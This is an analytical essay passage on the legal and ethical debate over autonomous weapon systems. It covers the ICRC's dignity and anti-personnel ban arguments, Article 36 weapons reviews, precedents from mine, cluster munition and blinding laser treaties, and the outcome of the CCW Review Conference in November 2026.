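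### Artillery, mines and the number of deaths

Several writers who may oppose AWS on other grounds doubt that dignity is a good reason to ban them. Sharkey (2018) lists Birnbacher, Pop and Saxton among the critics of relying on dignity. One difficulty is that armies have long killed people without regard to them as individuals. Soldiers who shell a trench ten kilometres away or lay a mine do not know whom they will kill.

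Mines are the weaker counterexample. The ICRC regards laying them as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill, so its argument also counts against anti-personnel mines. The treaty banning them gives the dignity argument only limited support, however, because campaigners relied mainly on the harm mines did to civilians, often long after the fighting had ended.

Artillery is harder to reconcile with the dignity argument. The ICRC can answer that a person chose to shell a particular trench at a particular moment and can give reasons for the choice, but nobody considered the individual soldiers in it. If dignity requires someone to decide on each person's death, much artillery fire violates it too, and the ICRC does not propose to ban artillery. If it is enough for someone to choose a particular group at a particular place and time, artillery is acceptable, but some anti-personnel AWS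 might be too, such as a gun that an operator switches to automatic mode for two minutes against an assault she can see.

The ICRC concedes that it is hard to say when people have handed the decision to a machine. Its moral argument is therefore much stronger against a drone that searches a district for hours than against that gun. The case for banning both also has to rely on the risk that the gun will shoot someone trying to surrender.

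The other objection is that saving lives may matter more than who makes the decision. Suppose soldiers would kill twenty civilians in an operation and an AWS would kill ten. It would be hard to tell the families of the ten additional victims that their relatives had to die so that a human could make each decision. In 2018 the ICRC replied that claims of reduced risk lacked evidence and depended on the circumstances, whereas the loss of dignity was a more universal concern. But the universality of the concern does not show that it outweighs ten lives.

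The ICRC gave a better reply in its 2021 position, arguing that the relevant comparison is between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using AWS against targets they do not specifically choose. Armies can use better sensors and more precise munitions in either case, so they seldom need to choose between protecting dignity and saving lives.

An army doesn't need an AWS to keep its own soldiers out of danger either, since remotely controlled weapons can do that. Speed can be a good reason to remove the human decision in missile defence, where people may be too slow to react, but it is less often decisive against soldiers on foot.

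The conflict remains if jamming has cut the link to the operator and an AWS would reliably kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. In such a case, a complete ban on anti-personnel AWS would lead to more civilian deaths, and the dignity argument does not establish that those deaths are justified. But an exception would be difficult to contain, because an army that fielded AWS for use under jamming could use them just as easily when the link was working. The ICRC also pointed out in 2021 that many remotely controlled systems could already identify or select targets, and that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could let them apply force autonomously.

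## Weapons reviews, earlier weapons and the call for a treaty

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state party to review the legality of a new weapon when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. A government that buys a drone abroad must therefore review it even if the seller's government has already done so. According to the ICRC, a state must also repeat the review after any modification that alters the weapon's function or effects. For example, a software upgrade that lets a remotely controlled drone strike targets on its own should trigger a new review.

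The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, but the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy. The ICRC considers reviews critical for all armed forces. Droege discussed the importance of reviews in her 2021 interview for Law and the Future of War, but the detailed reasoning comes from the ICRC's position paper.

### What a review can establish

The reviewer has to be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use. This is fairly simple for a rifle, which does the same thing wherever a soldier fires it. For an AWS, the reviewer has to anticipate how the sensors and software will respond to surroundings the army has not yet encountered. If nobody can predict or explain the weapon's behaviour, she cannot complete the assessment.

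Tests help, but they cannot cover every setting. Suppose she wants to test a munition that targets tanks in six kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and four times of day, near ten types of civilian vehicle and against five enemy countermeasures. That makes 6,000 combinations, so testing each one a hundred times would take 600,000 trials. Even if a hundred trials of one combination produced no errors, they would only rule out an error rate above about 3% for that combination, at the usual 95% confidence level. Simulation makes trials cheaper, but it includes only the conditions its designers thought of.

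An autonomous weapon may also change after a reviewer approves it. Engineers might update its recognition software every few weeks, whereas a shell stays much the same for years. The ICRC requires a new review whenever such a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. If the software keeps learning after activation, the change happens during the attack, when nobody can review it.

Approving a type of weapon does not make every attack with it lawful. A commander may release munitions near a market using a weapon that passed review for use in open desert. Reviewers can attach conditions, such as a ban on use in towns, but these protect civilians only if the commander's orders include them and she follows them.

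Outsiders can seldom check these reviews. Each state conducts its own, Article 36 does not require states to publish the results, and few do. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since an enemy would learn from a full report how to deceive the weapon. But it also prevents other governments from knowing whether the tests were demanding, or whether a review took place at all.

### Better reviews instead of new law

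A government that opposes a treaty could accept all these criticisms and conclude that states should conduct better reviews instead. States already have a duty to review new weapons. Reviewers can see classified test results and respond to a new technology in months, while diplomats may take decades. States could also share their test methods without revealing the results for particular weapons. The ICRC's statement that a rigorous review "should already lead to the imposition of many of these limits" lends this position some support.

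A reviewer applies the law as her own government reads it, so reviewers in two states could get identical results from testing the same munition and still reach opposite conclusions in good faith. One state might hold that every strike is a separate attack that begins at activation, while the other holds that activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. More testing would not resolve this disagreement. The ICRC therefore wants states to agree on what the law requires of AWS and write it down.

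A reviewer also cannot reject a weapon under a rule that is not yet law. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons rests partly on ethics, and unless the Martens Clause is a binding test, an ethical objection alone gives the reviewer no legal ground for rejection.

Better reviews would be useful even with a treaty, because the ICRC's proposed rules include no inspection system and each state would still largely check its own weapons. A treaty would also make the reviewer's task easier, since determining whether a target profile represents a person is much simpler than determining whether every possible strike would be lawful.

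### Earlier promises of humane weapons

Some supporters of military AI say it will help armed forces obey the law and spare civilians. Droege told the Security Council that promoters of new weapons had made such claims for as long as the ICRC could remember. They had advertised chemical weapons as "more benign than artillery" in the First World War and blinding lasers as "less lethal than bullets" in the 1980s.

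Both claims were partly true. Gas killed a smaller share of the soldiers it injured than shellfire did, and blinding lasers leave soldiers alive. States banned both weapons anyway, because they found poisoning and permanent blindness unacceptable even if fewer soldiers died. The examples therefore support the view that a weapon should be judged on more than how many people it kills. They are weaker evidence that promoters get the number of deaths wrong. Blinding lasers are no evidence of how such promises turn out in war, since states banned them before armies fielded them.

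Precision-guided bombs are a harder case for Droege. One guided bomb can destroy a bridge that an air force would once have attacked with hundreds of unguided ones, so the promised gain in precision was real. But an air force can also use that efficiency to attack many more targets, including some in cities that it would previously have left alone. This fits her complaint that new technologies have led to "acceleration, amplification and escalation of destruction".

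She also told the Council that today's most technologically advanced conflicts had brought "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. She named no conflict and gave no figures. Heavy explosives in crowded cities, or commanders who tolerate many civilian deaths, might have caused more of the devastation than any new technology did. Even if AI contributed, it may have done so through decision-support systems rather than AWS. Researchers would have to compare similar strikes with and without autonomy to isolate its effect, and armies rarely release the data for that.

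The history justifies asking promoters for evidence before believing them. Droege drew much the same conclusion and asked the Council for regulation based on a "realistic assessment" of AI systems.

### Mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The ICRC looks to earlier treaties for rules that states could adapt to AWS. The oldest of these treaties dates from 1907, when states agreed to limit an autonomous weapon, the naval mine that explodes on contact with a ship. They required an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it.

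States adopted a protocol on land mines under the CCW in 1980 and strengthened it in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. A year later, most states decided that these restrictions were inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned them, but left mines that target vehicles legal. The ICRC credits the mine ban treaty with a vast decrease in the number of victims. Its proposal for AWS has the same structure, with a ban on weapons that target people and limits on the rest.

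The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is a more mixed precedent for the ICRC's position. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The ICRC cites this as an example of limiting the scale of an attack and of treating objects differently from people. But the exemption also shows that autonomy can be an improvement on some older weapons. It favours weapons that find their own targets because they are less indiscriminate than bomblets that scatter over a wide area.

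Blinding lasers are the ICRC's best example of acting early. States banned them in 1995 under Protocol IV to the CCW, and the ICRC says the ban succeeded because no army had yet fielded them. It contrasts this with anti-personnel mines, which military powers are reluctant to give up before their rivals do.

The comparison with blinding lasers was more useful ten years ago than it is now. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a brief for diplomats, describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Armies also have more to lose from a ban than they did with blinding lasers, since a drone that keeps working under jamming can be very valuable. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons might work if states agreed on it soon, since the use of these weapons still appears to be rare.

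Bans can also weaken after states adopt them. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine treaty. Droege and Maya Brehm wrote about mines on the ICRC's law and policy blog, in an article subtitled *the false promise of security through exceptionalism in war*. As the subtitle indicates, they reject the idea that a state makes itself safer by treating its situation as an exception. The same reasoning would count against a government that supports limits on AWS in general but wants an exemption because its neighbour is dangerous. That government would still fear that its neighbour will ignore the rules.

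### The treaty the ICRC wants

The ICRC's proposal consists of two bans and several restrictions. The table shows how they would apply to a munition that hunts tanks.

| Proposed rule | Effect on the munition |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on unpredictable AWS | Users must be able to understand, predict and explain how it works and what it will do |
| Ban on anti-personnel AWS | Its target profile may not represent people |
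| Limit on targets | It may strike tanks, but not civilian lorries that an army has borrowed |
| Limits on time and area | It may operate only for a set period in a set area |
| Limit on scale | It may make only a set number of strikes |
| Limit on situations | Users may release it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | An operator must be able to watch it and stop it in time, as far as feasible; otherwise it must destroy or disable itself |

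As the ICRC reads IHL, the ban on unpredictable AWS and the limits on time, area and scale would mainly put existing law into terms that states had agreed. The ICRC proposes no figures for the limits, so negotiators would have to decide how long "a set period" could be, for example ten minutes or ten days.

Other rules would go further than IHL does now. The clearest example is the limit on situations. Existing law allows an attack that will harm civilians if the harm is not excessive, but under the ICRC's rule an AWS could not be active where civilians are present. Read literally, that would also rule out using an automatic gun to shoot down rockets over a town, although the gun may save the people below. Negotiators would need an exception for such defences, or a definition of "situation" that covers only the airspace where the gun strikes.

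### What the experts' draft left out

By July 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts had a draft text that would prohibit the use of an AWS if users could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. The draft also contained measures for human judgement and control and a requirement to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it was "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations.

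The ICRC found two important gaps in the draft. It had no ban on anti-personnel AWS, and it no longer included the provision in earlier versions that limited targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC feared that without these measures, the text would do little more than restate IHL.

The ICRC proposed a ban on any autonomous weapon system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Besides the legal risks in combat, the ICRC warned that police might use such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire them. A treaty among states could reduce the number of these weapons available to steal, copy or buy, though it would not stop a determined terrorist.

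On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a treaty. In 2023 they had asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026. In the new appeal they said that "negotiations must begin now", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted them. They did not call for a blanket ban, as Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted.

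### Why some states oppose a treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Washington prefers guidelines. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Russia, India and Turkey supported this position, and that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back it.

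Opponents have a point where the proposal would restate existing law, because a state willing to break the old rule might break the new one too. Their argument is weaker where governments disagree about what the existing rules require. It also does not rebut the case for a ban on anti-personnel AWS, because such a ban may go beyond existing law.

Military advantage is probably another reason. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. A government may sincerely believe that the law is adequate even if that belief also serves its interests.

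### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November for their Review Conference, a month after Droege called on states to set rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. The conference's chair suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany proposed leaving the legal status open. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority in favour of binding rules midway through the week.

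The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement, even one that a majority supports. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters gave up one phrase after another on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. His account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him, but it matches the outcome.

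On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, again by consensus. The rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The decision keeps the major military powers in the discussion, but it does not commit them to either ban the ICRC wants, and each of them can still veto the result.

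Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as governments did when they negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Droege's request to the Security Council would allow this, because she asked for a binding instrument "as soon as possible" without specifying where states should negotiate it. Supporters could then adopt stronger rules without Russia's consent, but Russia would not have to join. Russia, China and the United States have not joined the mine treaty.
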